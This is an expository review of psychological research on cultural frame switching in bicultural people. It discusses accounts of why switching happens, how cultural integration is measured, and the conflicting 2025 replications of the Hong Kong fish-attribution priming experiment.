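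The first two objections do not explain the "happy nuts", since that result concerns which words the students used when asked only to name things in English. The objection about proficiency is more serious, although recent immigrants are not the only people who slow down in a similar way. Roychoudhuri, Prasad and Mishra (2016), in *Iconic Native Culture Cues Inhibit Second Language Production in a Non-immigrant Population*, asked non-immigrant bilingual speakers of Bengali and English to name objects shown against a background picture. The speakers were slower in English when the background was an icon of Bengali culture than when it was neutral. The effect could still be smaller, or absent, in people whose English is very good.

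These experiments make it unlikely that all frame switching is impression management. But they don't particularly support the idea that people switch to a perceived consensus. When a student says "happy nuts", one association has brought up another, as in the account of two alternating frames, and the student isn't relying on a view about what most Chinese people believe. The experiments also concern word choice, so people could still manage impressions when they explain behavior or rate their values.

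### Why switching can look insincere

People who see someone behave differently in different company may assume the change is deliberate and think less of that person for it. West, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit*, gave 97 white Canadian students a description of Miguel Wong, a fictional Canadian of Chinese and Mexican descent. In one version, Miguel was calm and introverted with Chinese people and energetic and extraverted with Mexicans. In another he behaved much the same with both groups, and a third did not describe his behaviour. On a seven-point scale, the students rated his authenticity at 4.18 when he switched, 6.14 when he did not, and 5.23 when they did not know how he behaved. Those who thought him less authentic also found him less likeable, trustworthy and warm.

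Part of this difference may be due to the wording. The version in which Miguel did not switch described him outright as "consistent", so students could easily guess what the study was about. West and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but argue that students could respond as predicted only if they already associated consistency with authenticity.

Biculturals judged themselves similarly. West and colleagues asked 127 of them, living in the United States or Canada, to write about either a time with one of their cultural groups when they would have behaved differently with the other, a time when they would have behaved the same, or how their morning and evening routines differed. The participants then rated how authentic they had felt at the time. The ratings averaged 4.37 for switching, 4.99 for not switching and 5.29 for the daily routines.

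The participants were recalling how they had felt, so this finding may not show that switching feels inauthentic at the time. The researchers note that introverts feel more authentic while acting extraverted but remember feeling less so, presumably because they think acting out of character must be inauthentic. Biculturals may likewise have judged their past behavior by a Western idea of authenticity. In another study that West and colleagues cite, Japanese participants considered a self that adapts to its surroundings to be more of a true self. The biculturals' memory of feeling inauthentic may therefore itself reflect what they think people around them believe. West and colleagues suggest repeating the study in Japanese to see whether the result reverses.

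Neither study measured what participants believed while switching. Someone who is quieter with their grandparents than with their friends may hold the same opinions around both, and may not be pretending with either.

### Comparing it with two alternating frames

Both accounts need accessibility and applicability, because a consensus can influence an answer only if it comes to mind and bears on the question. In the first account, the cue brings to mind the idea that groups act, while in the second it brings to mind the idea that people here think groups act.

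Much of the evidence fits both accounts. For example, immigrants with a strong desire for definite answers adapt faster than other immigrants if they arrive alone, but more slowly if they arrive with others from home. Zou and colleagues explain this by saying that such people seek agreement with whoever is around them. The first account can also explain it, because a person in a hurry for an answer would use whichever frame comes to mind, and company from home would keep the home frame in mind.

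The consensus account better explains why biculturals with the same background respond differently to the same cue. In the fourth study, the effect of a letter from Boston depended on what the student thought Americans believed. The account also explains how a visitor can take on some local habits of judgment within months, since learning what people in a place think is much quicker than coming to agree with them. And it allows personal beliefs to stay the same while answers change. The Hong Kong students' ratings of their own beliefs did not differ between the two letters, although they gave those ratings after a ten-minute break, when the letter's influence may have faded.

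The account doesn't easily explain contrast responses, in which people react against a cue. These people must know what the culture's members think, but that knowledge doesn't explain why they would move away from it. It is also unclear whether personal beliefs always stay the same. Someone who treats wide agreement as evidence may change their own beliefs when they think of a different community, which makes it hard to distinguish relying on others' beliefs from having one's own.

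An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by changing what students believe others think before showing them the pictures. Researchers could tell Hong Kong students about a survey, real or invented, in which most Hong Kong people said that personality matters far more than circumstances. If the students switch to what others are thought to believe, Chinese pictures should lead them to give more internal explanations of the fish's behavior. If the pictures activate a theory the students absorbed in childhood, one survey should make little difference.

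## Views on which two cultures are integrated

Both accounts assume that a bicultural has two things to switch between, either two sets of theories about behavior or two ideas of what other people think. Some biculturals would say they instead have one outlook, shaped by both cultures.

Psychologists use the word "integration" for several ways of bringing cultures together. One is having a blended frame. A woman with a Chinese father and an Irish mother, for example, might explain people's behavior in a mixed way that she has never thought about. Another is having two identities that feel compatible. Her cousin might move happily between two sets of relatives without wondering whether their ideas agree. A third is reasoning about how two viewpoints connect. Her brother might have worked out when he thinks each side of the family is right about duty, but still feel torn whenever they discuss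 his marriage.

The psychologist John Berry's influential framework adds to the confusion by using "integration" to mean identifying strongly with both cultures, which all three relatives may do. In *Bicultural Identity Integration (BII)*, Benet-Martínez and Haritatos (2005) object that this definition does not describe how people combine the two cultures.

### One blended frame

Frame switching requires cues that belong more to one culture than to the other. If a child grows up eating dumplings and Christmas pudding at the same table, a dumpling may remind them of home as a whole rather than China in particular. Martin and Shao (2016), in *Early immersive culture mixing*, propose that children in such homes form a single hybrid frame. They call people who grew up this way "innate" multiculturals, although the difference comes from upbringing, not birth. People who became multicultural in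 any other way are "achieved" multiculturals, and should have a separate frame for each culture.

As they predicted, Martin and Shao found that achieved multiculturals switched frames, both in how they explained behavior and in what they paid attention to, while innate multiculturals kept to one frame on both measures. Innate multiculturals also described their cultural identity as more integrated.

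The early experiments in Hong Kong, where students did switch, probably fit this theory. Those students mostly met one culture at home and the other at school, so Martin and Shao would probably count them as achieved multiculturals, who are predicted to switch. Under the theory, growing up in a mixed city is not enough to prevent switching, because the cultures have to come mixed together at home.

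The theory might also explain why Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales more recently found no switching in Hong Kong. Perhaps more of today's students grew up in homes that mixed Chinese and Western customs. But a weak prime or an unsuitable task would also produce no effect, so this explanation is worth little unless researchers ask the students about their homes.

A similar problem affects Martin and Shao's own result. Someone who gives the same kind of answer after every cue may have a hybrid frame, or may have only one culture's frame and little to switch to. *The role of early immersive culture mixing in cultural identifications of multiculturals* (Martin, Shao and Thomas, 2019) gives some reason to consider the second possibility. In two studies of Chinese Australians, those from more mixed homes identified more strongly with both a hybrid culture and Australian culture, but no more strongly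 with Chinese culture. Some of them may explain behavior as other Australians do. To show that a frame is a hybrid, researchers would need to find that people who have it answer differently from people raised in either culture alone.

Researchers also can't assign people to childhoods at random, so Martin and Shao call their study a quasi-experiment. Parents who mix cultures at home may differ from other parents in education, in how well they speak the local language, or in whom they married. In a thesis on the same theory, Martin added a study that compared the same people under different conditions, and another about switching at work. Repeated testing can show whether an individual switches, but it doesn't remove differences between families. Martin concludes that mixing at home is associated with a hybrid frame and a hybrid identity.

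Research on language learning provides some indirect support for these views. In *The Interplay Between Bicultural Blending and Dual Language Acquisition*, Nguyen and Ahmadpanah (2014) asked 149 bilingual Mexican American students how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel part of a combined culture". The 31 who had learned English and Spanish at the same time averaged 4.20 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.71 for those who had learned one language first. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how many generations a student's family had been in the United States. But the statements describe how students see themselves, which may not match the cultural frames they use.

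A blended frame may also differ from both cultures rather than fall halfway between them. In *More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, West, Zhang and colleagues (2017) criticize researchers for treating biculturals as the sum of two cultural influences. They propose a "transformative theory", in which the ways people handle two cultures (hybridizing, integrating or switching between them) can produce motives, ways of thinking and self-concepts that neither culture would produce alone. British Indian cooking, which Huynh and colleagues mention, is a simple example of such a hybrid, since chicken tikka masala belongs to neither British nor Indian tradition.

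Switching can also lead a person to form a view about both cultures. Someone who has had to change manners between home and school for years may notice that politeness depends on the company, and still switch while holding that view. Someone who has always lived among people with the same manners may never have reason to think about it. West and colleagues offer hypotheses and report no new experiments. The most convincing evidence for their theory would be biculturals whose answers fall outside the range between the two cultures' typical answers, because answers within that range could come from adding the two influences together.

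A person with a blended frame has not necessarily reconciled the two cultures. For example, a child may learn from one parent never to contradict an elder and from the other always to speak up about a mistake. The child may absorb both rules as "how we do things in our family", but they still conflict when an elder makes a mistake.

### Two identities that feel compatible

Most research on integration concerns how people feel about their identities. Bicultural identity integration is the degree to which a person feels that their two cultural identities are compatible and blended rather than conflicting and separate. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires.

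The earliest version of the integration measure was a short paragraph about someone who "keeps American and Chinese cultures separate and feels conflicted about these two cultures". Participants rated how well it described them, and researchers took a low rating as a sign of integration. The researchers had also tried a paragraph about someone who finds the two cultures compatible, but the ratings bunched toward one end, perhaps because people like to think of themselves that way.

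The original paragraph asks about separation and conflict together, so a person who keeps Chinese and American life apart and is content to do so cannot answer accurately. When Benet-Martínez and Haritatos asked 133 Chinese Americans about the two in different questions, the answers were largely unrelated. Later versions therefore measure each component separately, and people rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5.

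| Component | Agreement suggests integration | Agreement suggests a lack of it |
|---|---|---|
| Blendedness | "I feel part of a combined culture" | "I keep Mexican and American cultures separate" |
| Harmony | "I do not see conflict between the Chinese and American ways of doing things" | "I feel trapped between the two cultures" |

The current version has 19 items, which Huynh tested on more than a thousand bicultural students. Harmony and blendedness had a correlation of 0.36, so differences in one accounted for only about 13% of the differences in the other. According to Huynh and colleagues, people tend to report less harmony if they are anxious by temperament, have experienced discrimination or have strained relations with people from other cultures. Blendedness is more closely associated with speaking English well and having spent longer in the United States. Martin and colleagues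 likewise found that growing up in a mixed home predicted blendedness but had no clear link with harmony.

The best-known finding about felt compatibility predates this distinction. In three studies published in 2002, Benet-Martínez, Leu, Lee and Morris used the original paragraph to compare Chinese Americans who felt more opposition between their cultures with those who felt less. Those who felt their cultures were compatible gave more external explanations after seeing Chinese icons and more internal ones after seeing American icons, as in the Hong Kong experiments, while those who felt opposition did the reverse.

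These reversals are contrast responses. Because the paragraph mixes separation with conflict, the studies cannot show which one matters. The division into two groups was also relative, so people in the "opposition" group felt more opposition than the others in the sample, but not necessarily much.

Benet-Martínez and Haritatos explain the reversals as a reaction against what seems to be expected in a situation. Their example is Philip Roth's 1969 novel in which the hero feels especially Jewish in the Midwest and conspicuously American in Israel. The explanation is plausible for someone surrounded by people who expect them to fit in, but less plausible for someone alone with a picture of the Great Wall, unless the picture reminds them of such people.

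Huynh and colleagues suggest that people who feel conflict between their cultures may compare them so often that they come to think of them as opposites, so anything Chinese also brings American culture to mind. This could happen quickly, without the person noticing, and it wouldn't require any resistance. But the word "hot" may make people think of "cold" without making them stop thinking about heat. Similarly, this explanation accounts for why both cultures come to mind, but not why the uncued one should have more influence.

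Another possibility, which Tadmor and Tetlock (2006) suggest in *Biculturalism*, is that people who feel conflict are still becoming bicultural. This fits the 2002 finding that these participants tended to speak English less well and identify less with American culture. But it doesn't explain why American pictures led them to give more typically Chinese answers, since a poorly learned American frame should only make those pictures less effective.

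Researchers later varied whether the cues were positive or negative, and the results are a problem for all three explanations. With positive cues, people who felt compatibility shifted toward the cued culture and people who felt conflict shifted away from it. With negative cues, both shifts reversed. If people who feel conflict resisted cultural expectations in general, or always thought of the other culture as well, it's not obvious why a negative cue would shift them toward the culture it represents.

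Perhaps people respond in line with cues that match their feelings about their cultures. Someone at ease with being Chinese American may accept a flattering image of Chinese family life, while someone who feels trapped by family duties may find an unflattering one more accurate. People who feel that their cultures fit together can also show a contrast response, so such a response does not mean that a person is divided.

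Contrast responses could also explain why some experiments find no effect. Shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, as with the letters from Hong Kong and Boston, and an experiment that does not measure how people feel about their cultures would not detect them.

People who feel that their two cultures conflict still respond to cultural cues, and they must have both frames to shift in either direction. People who feel that their cultures are compatible show ordinary switching most clearly. Feeling like one person who belongs to two cultures seems to make it easier to follow the cues of each.

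### Reasoning that connects two viewpoints

A person's feelings about two cultures are weak evidence of how well they have thought about them. Psychologists measure such thinking with integrative complexity, a score for reasoning that distinguishes several viewpoints and then connects them. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, call these steps differentiation and integration. Integration requires differentiation, because a person has to see more than one viewpoint before they can connect them.

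Trained scorers read a written or spoken paragraph and score it from 1 to 7. *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992) defines scores of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and uses the even numbers for answers in between. The following invented answers are about whether adults should consult their parents before taking a job.

- **1:** "People should choose their own jobs. It's their life, and parents who interfere only cause misery." The writer judges the question by a single standard.
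- **3:** "Choosing for yourself makes you independent. On the other hand, your parents made sacrifices for you and will have to live with your decision." The writer sees two considerations but does not relate them.
- **5:** "Independence matters, but so does what your parents stand to lose. If they depend on your income, they should have more say, even though that costs you some freedom." The writer now describes a trade-off and what it depends on.
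- **7:** "Whoever bears the consequences of a decision should have a say in it. Where a family lives on one income, that means the whole family, and where everyone has their own savings it mostly means the individual. Each custom makes sense where it began and can become unfair when people move. But the rule doesn't settle cases where the parents' only loss is disappointment." A general principle explains when each consideration matters, and the writer sees where the principle stops working.

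Length alone does not raise the score. Ten reasons for choosing one's job would still earn a low score if they all came from the same point of view. Scorers train for up to two weeks, until they agree closely with an expert. Scores of 7 are rare, and in most early studies that used short written tests, the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2.

The score measures an answer's structure, not its truth. A thoughtful essay on how two schools of astrology complement each other could earn a 7, and the first answer above might be right. A high score also doesn't show what the writer endorses, since a good mediator can connect two positions without accepting either.

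Tadmor and Tetlock apply the idea to people entering a new culture. In their model, how people handle conflicts between the two cultures' values depends on whom they have to answer to. Someone who answers only to old friends from home, or only to new colleagues, can dismiss the other culture's values. But if they have to justify a decision to both groups, they keep facing objections from each, and the discomfort pushes them to consider when and why each side is right. For example, a manager whose head office values bluntness and whose local staff value saving face might decide to raise mistakes in private, and publicly only when silence could hurt someone.

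Integrating the views of two cultures may not work if the cultures are too similar or too different. Tadmor and Tetlock expect people to ignore small differences, and to put off the decision or pass it to someone else when the differences are overwhelming.

Tadmor and Tetlock also use the model to criticize the priming experiments. Researchers show participants Chinese or American pictures, but not both at once, so participants have little chance to notice a conflict. An experiment with both sets of pictures, or with an audience from both cultures, would better test what happens when both frames are active.

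Tadmor and Tetlock count a person as integratively complex if they can blend two worldviews or specify when to use each one, so integration can consist of a rule for alternating. For example, a person might explain a committee's decision by the pressures on the group and a hermit's decision by the hermit's character, and have a good reason for the difference. This person alternates between frames, but chooses between them based on what they are trying to explain rather than on cues in their surroundings.

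In 2009 Tadmor, Tetlock and Kaiping Peng reported that people who had taken on two cultures reasoned in more complex ways than people who kept to one, when writing about work as well as about culture. The advantages may have limits, though. *Acculturation strategies and integrative complexity as predictors of overseas success* (2006), which tested 100 Israelis working in the United States, found that the benefits of complexity did not extend to technical performance.

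People who already think in complex ways may also find it easier to become bicultural, as Tadmor and Tetlock acknowledge. Following people over time helps separate the two possibilities. In *Expanding opportunities by opening your mind*, Maddux, Bivolaru and colleagues followed students through a ten-month international business course. Those who adapted to other cultures and learned more about them showed larger increases in integrative complexity. This makes it less likely that complex thinkers merely choose multicultural lives, although the students who made the effort may have been the ones who were ready to change.

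### Conflict can go with more complex thought

Benet-Martínez, Lee and Leu (2006) found that people who feel their two cultural identities are compatible describe those cultures in less complex ways. This suggests that the feeling of compatibility doesn't come from working out how the cultures fit together. *Exploring the Consequences of Biculturalism* (Benet-Martínez and Lee, 2009) gives the details.

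The researchers asked 261 Chinese American students to write ten statements describing American culture, Chinese culture or landscapes. The students then rated the paragraph about separate and conflicting cultures. Coders scored the statements from 1 to 5 on ten features, which the researchers combined into three measures. One, called density, reflected how many words and ideas the statements contained. Another reflected how abstract the statements were, and the third reflected whether the statements included and compared several perspectives.

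Compared with students who felt less conflict, those who felt more wrote denser and more abstract descriptions of the two cultures, relative to their descriptions of landscapes. Their statements about culture averaged 4.22 for density, compared with 3.12 for their statements about landscapes. This difference suggests that they were not simply more talkative or more intelligent.

The result is weaker for the measure closest to integrative complexity. Students who felt conflict averaged 1.43 on multiple perspectives and comparison when they described cultures and 1.25 when they described landscapes, both near the bottom of the scale. The effect of felt conflict varied with the topic in a general test, but the direct test of the researchers' prediction was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). People can also compare two cultures without connecting them. "Chinese families are close, but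 American families give you freedom" contains a comparison but would earn no more than a 3 on the seven-point scale.

The study found that people who felt more conflict wrote more complex descriptions, but most of the evidence concerns how much they wrote and how abstractly. That evidence does not show that they were better at working out how the cultures relate.

Benet-Martínez and Lee suggest that conflict makes people more critical of their cultures, or more alert to cues because they worry about behaving inappropriately. Another possible explanation is that writing detailed statements about the cultures' differences led students to report more conflict, since they described the cultures before rating how conflicted they felt. Writing about landscapes would not have had this effect. Measuring felt conflict a week earlier would help decide between these explanations.

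Another possibility is that people who feel their two cultures are compatible have already worked through the conflict between them. In Tadmor and Tetlock's model, conflict would lead to complex reasoning, which would resolve the conflict and leave the person less reason to think about it again. But someone who had resolved it this way should still be able to explain how when asked to describe the cultures. These students wrote less complex descriptions, so some of them may never have felt much conflict.

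### What predicts switching, and what harmony leaves open

Only blending the two cultures into one frame clearly predicts no switching, because a cue for either culture brings the same mixture to mind. Felt compatibility predicts switching toward the cued culture, at least when the cue is pleasant, while felt conflict predicts switching toward the other one.

Connected reasoning does not lead to such a simple prediction. Suedfeld and colleagues report that people score higher on integrative complexity when they have time to think than when they have to hurry. Someone might write an excellent essay on how individuals and groups both cause behavior, and an hour later, after a picture brings the idea to mind, say that a fish is fleeing from the others. With time to reflect, the same person might reject the picture's influence. Priming experiments and complexity studies measure different moments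 in a person's thinking, so neither can replace the other.

Feeling no conflict is also weak evidence that a person has reconciled two sets of claims, because people can feel that way without comparing the claims. Huynh and colleagues describe a study of Vietnamese Americans in which people who endorsed only one culture's values reported more harmony than people who endorsed both. Some of those who felt no conflict apparently held too few of the other culture's values for a conflict to arise. People may also fail to notice a conflict because they keep the cultures apart, like the woman who warns her son about wet hair in the morning and blames viruses at dinner. Conversely, discrimination may make someone feel torn between two cultures whose ideas are compatible.

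Friendships may have a similar effect. Huynh and colleagues cite a study which found that the more integrated Chinese Americans felt, the more likely their friends from the two cultures were to know each other. Tadmor and Tetlock's model suggests that such mixed company would provoke conflict and complex thought, and it may do so at first. But friends who get along also show that people can disagree about family duty and still have dinner together, which could make the disagreement feel less important even if it is never resolved.

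Even a successful compromise may leave the original disagreement unresolved. Suppose parents believe that families should choose whom their children marry, while their children believe the choice is their own. They agree that the parents will suggest partners and the children will have the final say. Everyone may be happy, and the children may honestly report that they feel no conflict between their cultures. But if someone asks the children who has the right to decide, they still have to say that their parents are wrong, give up their own view, or explain what each side has right.

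## Whether cultural images really shift judgment

Much of the case for frame switching depends on experiments in which pictures of a culture changed how biculturals explained something. In 2025 two teams published new versions of the fish experiment. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales ran it six times in Hong Kong, with 2,671 people in all, and found no effect. But Wang and colleagues found effects several times larger than the original among students in Hong Kong and mainland China.

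Both teams accept that Chinese and American people tend to explain behavior differently. The question is whether a few pictures can move a bicultural person from one pattern toward the other.

### Reading an effect size

Both teams report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. In the original rating experiment in Hong Kong, the groups shown American and Chinese pictures differed by 0.94 points on average and the standard deviation was about 2.5, so d was 0.38.

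One way to interpret such a number is to compare the answers of two people, one chosen at random from each group. If the pictures have no effect, the person who saw American pictures will give the more internal answer half the time. The table shows how often that person would give the more internal answer with the effects researchers have reported, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

| Result | d | How often the person who saw American pictures gives the more internal answer |
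|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 50% |
| Original ratings, Hong Kong | 0.38 | 61% |
| Wang and colleagues, mainland students | 1.06 | 77% |
| Wang and colleagues, Hong Kong students | 1.48 | 85% |

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales code shifts in the predicted direction as negative, so their paper reports the original result as −0.380, and a positive number means that people shifted in the opposite direction.

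### Six experiments in Hong Kong

Before each experiment, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales publicly recorded their predictions and how they would analyze the answers. This preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. They also calculated each experiment's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For an effect as large as the original, power ranged from about 70% to 90%. If the pictures still had that much influence, the chance of all six experiments missing it would be about one in 30,000.

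| Year | Participants | What was new | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 369 students | Original pictures, individual random assignment | −0.069 |
| 2019 | 434 students | Newer pictures | 0.289 |
| 2019 | 330 adults aged 30 or over | An older generation | −0.095 |
| 2021 | 565 adults aged 18 to 39 | A leading fish that stands out | −0.078 |
| 2022 | 451 people aged 18 to 25 | English only | 0.169 |
| 2022 | 522 adults aged 18 to 65 | Chinese only | −0.002 |

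The first experiment stayed closest to the original. Students sat in classrooms, looked at the original pictures and wrote ten statements about the culture they had seen. Their ratings of the fish averaged 8.66 after Chinese pictures and 8.83 after American ones. When they explained the fish in their own words, 92% gave an internal explanation after Chinese pictures, compared with 85% after American ones. This difference was in the opposite of the predicted direction, although it could easily be due to chance.

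Each later experiment addressed a possible explanation for this failure. The original Chinese pictures might have been too nationalistic and the Western ones too American, so the second experiment used a set that Ng and colleagues had published in 2016, with more cultural and European images. The Chinese pictures then made ratings significantly more internal, the opposite of the prediction. Students may also no longer have been growing up bicultural, so the third experiment recruited people with an average age of 43 who had spent at least part of their childhood under British rule.

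The fish in the first three experiments were all the same color, but the 2003 studies had found an effect only when the leader stood out, so the fourth experiment used the picture from those studies. It also let people choose their language, so English instructions could have cancelled the influence of Chinese pictures, or the reverse. The fifth experiment used only English and returned to people of student age, and the sixth used only Chinese.

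Combining the six experiments gives a d of 0.035 with a standard error of 0.047. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.06 to 0.13, far from the original −0.38. People's explanations in their own words give almost the same combined result (0.036), compared with −0.716 in the original. The paper misreports the p-values for these two results as .342 and .319. The Z scores beside them (0.732 and 0.750) correspond to about .46 and .45, which are even further from statistical significance, so the error doesn't change the null result.

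To check whether contrast responses had canceled out ordinary shifts in the average, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales also measured how strong people's Chinese and Western selves were. They found no evidence, in either exploratory or preregistered analyses, that the pictures affected people with strong and weak cultural selves differently. People who scored above the median on both selves, who should be the most bicultural, did not respond to the pictures either.

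Another possible problem is that Hong Kong people now give internal explanations so often that the task has little room to register a change. In the first experiment, more than eight in ten gave them whatever they had seen. But this would only stop American pictures from raising the figure, and Chinese pictures had plenty of room to lower it. The rating scale could also pick up differences between people. In the fourth experiment, those who chose to answer in Chinese gave ratings about a point and a half lower than those who chose English, though this doesn't show that language changed their answers, since they chose it themselves.

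### Large effects in two places

Wang and colleagues first tested 107 students in Hong Kong. Some saw eight American icons, such as Abraham Lincoln and the Capitol, and others saw eight Chinese ones, such as Confucius and the Great Wall. Both groups rated how much they liked each picture and said which country it stood for. A control group rated pictures of nature. Everyone then saw two cartoons of a fish swimming in front of or behind a group, and answered five questions about each on a scale from 1 to 5. A higher average across the ten answers meant a more internal explanation.

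They repeated this in mainland China with 272 college students and 258 adults aged 43 to 70, who were born before the country began opening its economy in 1978.

| Average score (1 to 5) | Chinese pictures | Neutral pictures | American pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong students | 2.70 | 3.07 | 3.24 |
| Mainland students | 2.96 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| Older mainland adults | 2.89 | 2.93 | 3.00 |

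In both groups of students, most of the change came from the Chinese pictures. In Hong Kong, the difference between American and neutral pictures was not statistically significant (p = .121). The pattern was the opposite in the 2003 Hong Kong study, so these students do not seem to have had the Chinese frame in mind already.

The older adults had less contact with Western culture when they were young, so the theory predicts that they should not respond to the pictures. *Is China Now Bicultural?*, a post by one of the study's researchers, reports finding no earlier experiment of this kind with such a comparison group. The group is valuable because an effect of the pictures' visual features alone should have appeared in older adults too.

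But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the older adults' scores also moved slightly in the predicted direction (d = 0.27, confidence interval −0.12 to 0.66). That range includes the original Hong Kong effect, so the pictures may have influenced these adults as much as they influenced students in the 1990s. The effect was reliably smaller than in mainland students, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that age could explain this, since older people may be less sensitive to priming. A better comparison group would be young people who know little about one of the cultures.

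The pictures also affected how the older adults answered a questionnaire about how far people see themselves as changeable and contradictory. This view of the self is more typical of East Asia, and the older adults scored higher after Chinese pictures than after neutral ones (d = 0.55). But among mainland students, American pictures raised the score. Wang and colleagues suggest that American pictures reminded students of the conflicting influences in their lives. That may be right, but they had expected American pictures to have the opposite effect.

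The questionnaire was also unreliable. The researchers dropped five of its 14 questions and adjusted the scores for people's tendency to agree with any statement. When they scored the full questionnaire without the adjustment, the older adults' response disappeared. Wang and colleagues disclose these choices, which do not affect the fish results. But a reader cannot tell which scoring method the researchers would have chosen before seeing the data, which is why preregistration matters.

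### Why the effect could be so large

An effect of 1.48 is surprisingly large for a brief look at eight pictures. Zou and colleagues gave a fish task to students in Hong Kong and the United States, and the two groups differed by roughly 0.5 in the same units. If cultural pictures only bring to mind ideas that the culture taught, it is hard to see how they could shift Hong Kong students' judgments by about three times the difference between those students and Americans. Oyserman and Lee (2008) combined earlier experiments that primed individualism and collectivism and found small to moderate effects, about as large as the differences between countries.

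The difference is partly due to how d is calculated. It depends on the spread of the answers as well as the gap between the averages, and a smaller spread makes d larger. Averaging ten answers reduces the spread because random variations tend to cancel out. The gap between Hong Kong students who saw American pictures and those who saw Chinese pictures was 0.54 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 14% of the scale's length. The gap in the original study was about 9%, so the two gaps are much closer than the d values of 1.48 and 0.38.

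The ten answers include one per cartoon to a question that closely resembles the older scale, with "leading" at one end and "being chased" at the other. When Wang and colleagues analyzed this question separately, the effect in Hong Kong was only about 0.6. The other questions are harder to interpret. For example, one asks whether the fish is an important member of the group, and the answer "important" counts as an external explanation, even though a leader is important too.

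The choice of scale helps explain why Wang and colleagues found an effect of 1.48 instead of 0.6, but not why Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, who used the older scale, found no effect.

### Whether Hong Kong has changed

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think their result is most likely due to changes in Hong Kong society since the 1990s. They cite polls in which the share of people aged 18 to 29 who identified as Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2021. Among older people it fell from 41.6% to 29.8%. Participants in their fourth experiment also said that Western culture influenced them more than Chinese culture did (4.95 versus 4.55 on a seven-point scale).

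These figures are weak evidence that people have lost the Chinese frame. Someone can stop calling themselves Chinese and still know how their grandparents would explain a quarrel. The average rating of 4.55 is also above the middle of the scale, so participants reported some Chinese influence. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales call their explanation speculative.

Another difficulty is that the first experiment found no effect in 2017, before the political conflict that changed the meaning of Chinese symbols for many young people peaked in 2019. The third experiment found none among people who grew up when the city was supposedly most bicultural. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales suggest that people may need continuing contact with both cultures to keep switching. This is possible, but the explanation now has to account for the lack of an effect both in young people, who never had the right upbringing,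 and in middle-aged people despite their having had it.

Wang and colleagues found a large effect in the same city at about the same time, which also counts against social change as a full explanation. They don't date their data, but some of their pictures came from a 2020 dissertation, and the journal received their paper in June 2024. The youngest of the older adults was 43 and born no later than 1978, so at least some of the mainland data must date from 2022 or earlier. They therefore probably ran the Hong Kong study after the 2019 protests and within a few years of the last three null experiments.

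Part of the explanation could still hold if the samples differed in how many participants were local. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales excluded anyone who was not local, which removed 61 people from their first experiment and 160 from their fifth. Wang and colleagues recruited students by mass email and describe no such exclusion. Hong Kong's universities have many students from the mainland, who may feel differently about Chinese symbols. If many of the 107 participants were mainlanders, the study is weaker evidence about people who grew up in Hong Kong.

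### Differences in procedure

The null results don't seem to be due to online testing, although people at home may pay little attention to the pictures. Wang and colleagues tested everyone online and found large effects, while the first experiment to find no effect took place in classrooms. In the fifth experiment, students tested in classrooms gave more internal ratings after Chinese pictures, the opposite of the predicted effect. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales also recorded how often people in two of the online experiments switched to another tab or program, and found no effect of the pictures among those who rarely did.

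Outdated images could matter more. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales point out that young people in Hong Kong may not know Mr. Bean, or may not connect a cartoon of the Monkey King with Chinese culture. From the second experiment on, they asked participants which culture the pictures represented, but a person can recognize a dragon as Chinese, as a tourist would, without Chinese ideas coming to mind. Wang and colleagues used many similar symbols, though, including a dragon and the Great Wall, so age alone cannot have made such images useless.

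The fish pictures also differ. Wang and colleagues used cartoons based on the 1994 animations and included a fish behind the group, which none of the null experiments did. A trailing fish might look rejected or independent, which could be easier to interpret in cultural terms than a fish in front. The null experiments may also have made people think too much. From the second experiment on, participants wrote about their reaction to every picture and then about how the culture affected their daily lives. People who have just examined a culture's influence on them may be less likely to use its ideas without noticing. None of these explanations has been ruled out, but each would make frame switching more delicate than the early experiments suggested.

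### Guessing, luck and selective publication

Asking people which country each picture stands for draws their attention to the experiment's purpose. A student who has just typed "China" eight times might suspect that the researchers want a Chinese answer. To give one, the student would also have to know which answer about the fish counts as Chinese, and some students may have learned that in a psychology class.

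This question alone probably didn't produce the result. The older mainland adults answered it too and hardly shifted, and participants in five of the null experiments also identified the culture in the pictures, though only once for the whole set. Guessing the study's purpose could still have contributed if students were better at it than older adults, or if ten questions about internal and external influences made the purpose more obvious than one scale did.

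Luck does not plausibly explain the results of either paper. If the pictures had no effect, a difference as large as the one Wang and colleagues found in Hong Kong would arise less than once in a million experiments, and they found another one on the mainland. Such a result is too unlikely to be the one success among a few dozen unpublished failures. Something systematic must have produced it, such as a real effect, students guessing the study's purpose or a mistake in handling the data. Both teams have put their data online, so other researchers can check for mistakes.

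Selective publication is a more serious concern for the older studies. Suppose the true effect is 0.38 and researchers test 35 people in each group. They will get a statistically significant result only about a third of the time, when their estimate happens to exceed about 0.47. If journals publish only the significant results, the effect will look reliable and larger than it is. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales doubt that the original findings were false positives, because several later studies found the same thing. But if journals preferred positive results, those later studies would have agreed whether or not the effect was real.

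### What similar experiments have found

Priming has a poor record when independent teams repeat earlier experiments. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 close replications of experiments in which subtle cues supposedly changed people's thoughts, attitudes or behavior. The 18 replications that involved an original researcher had an average effect size (d) of 0.40, and 12 of them succeeded. The other 52 had an average of 0.002, and none succeeded. Wang and colleagues had no part in the original Hong Kong research, so their result would be a rare independent success, although they changed too much to call it a direct replication.

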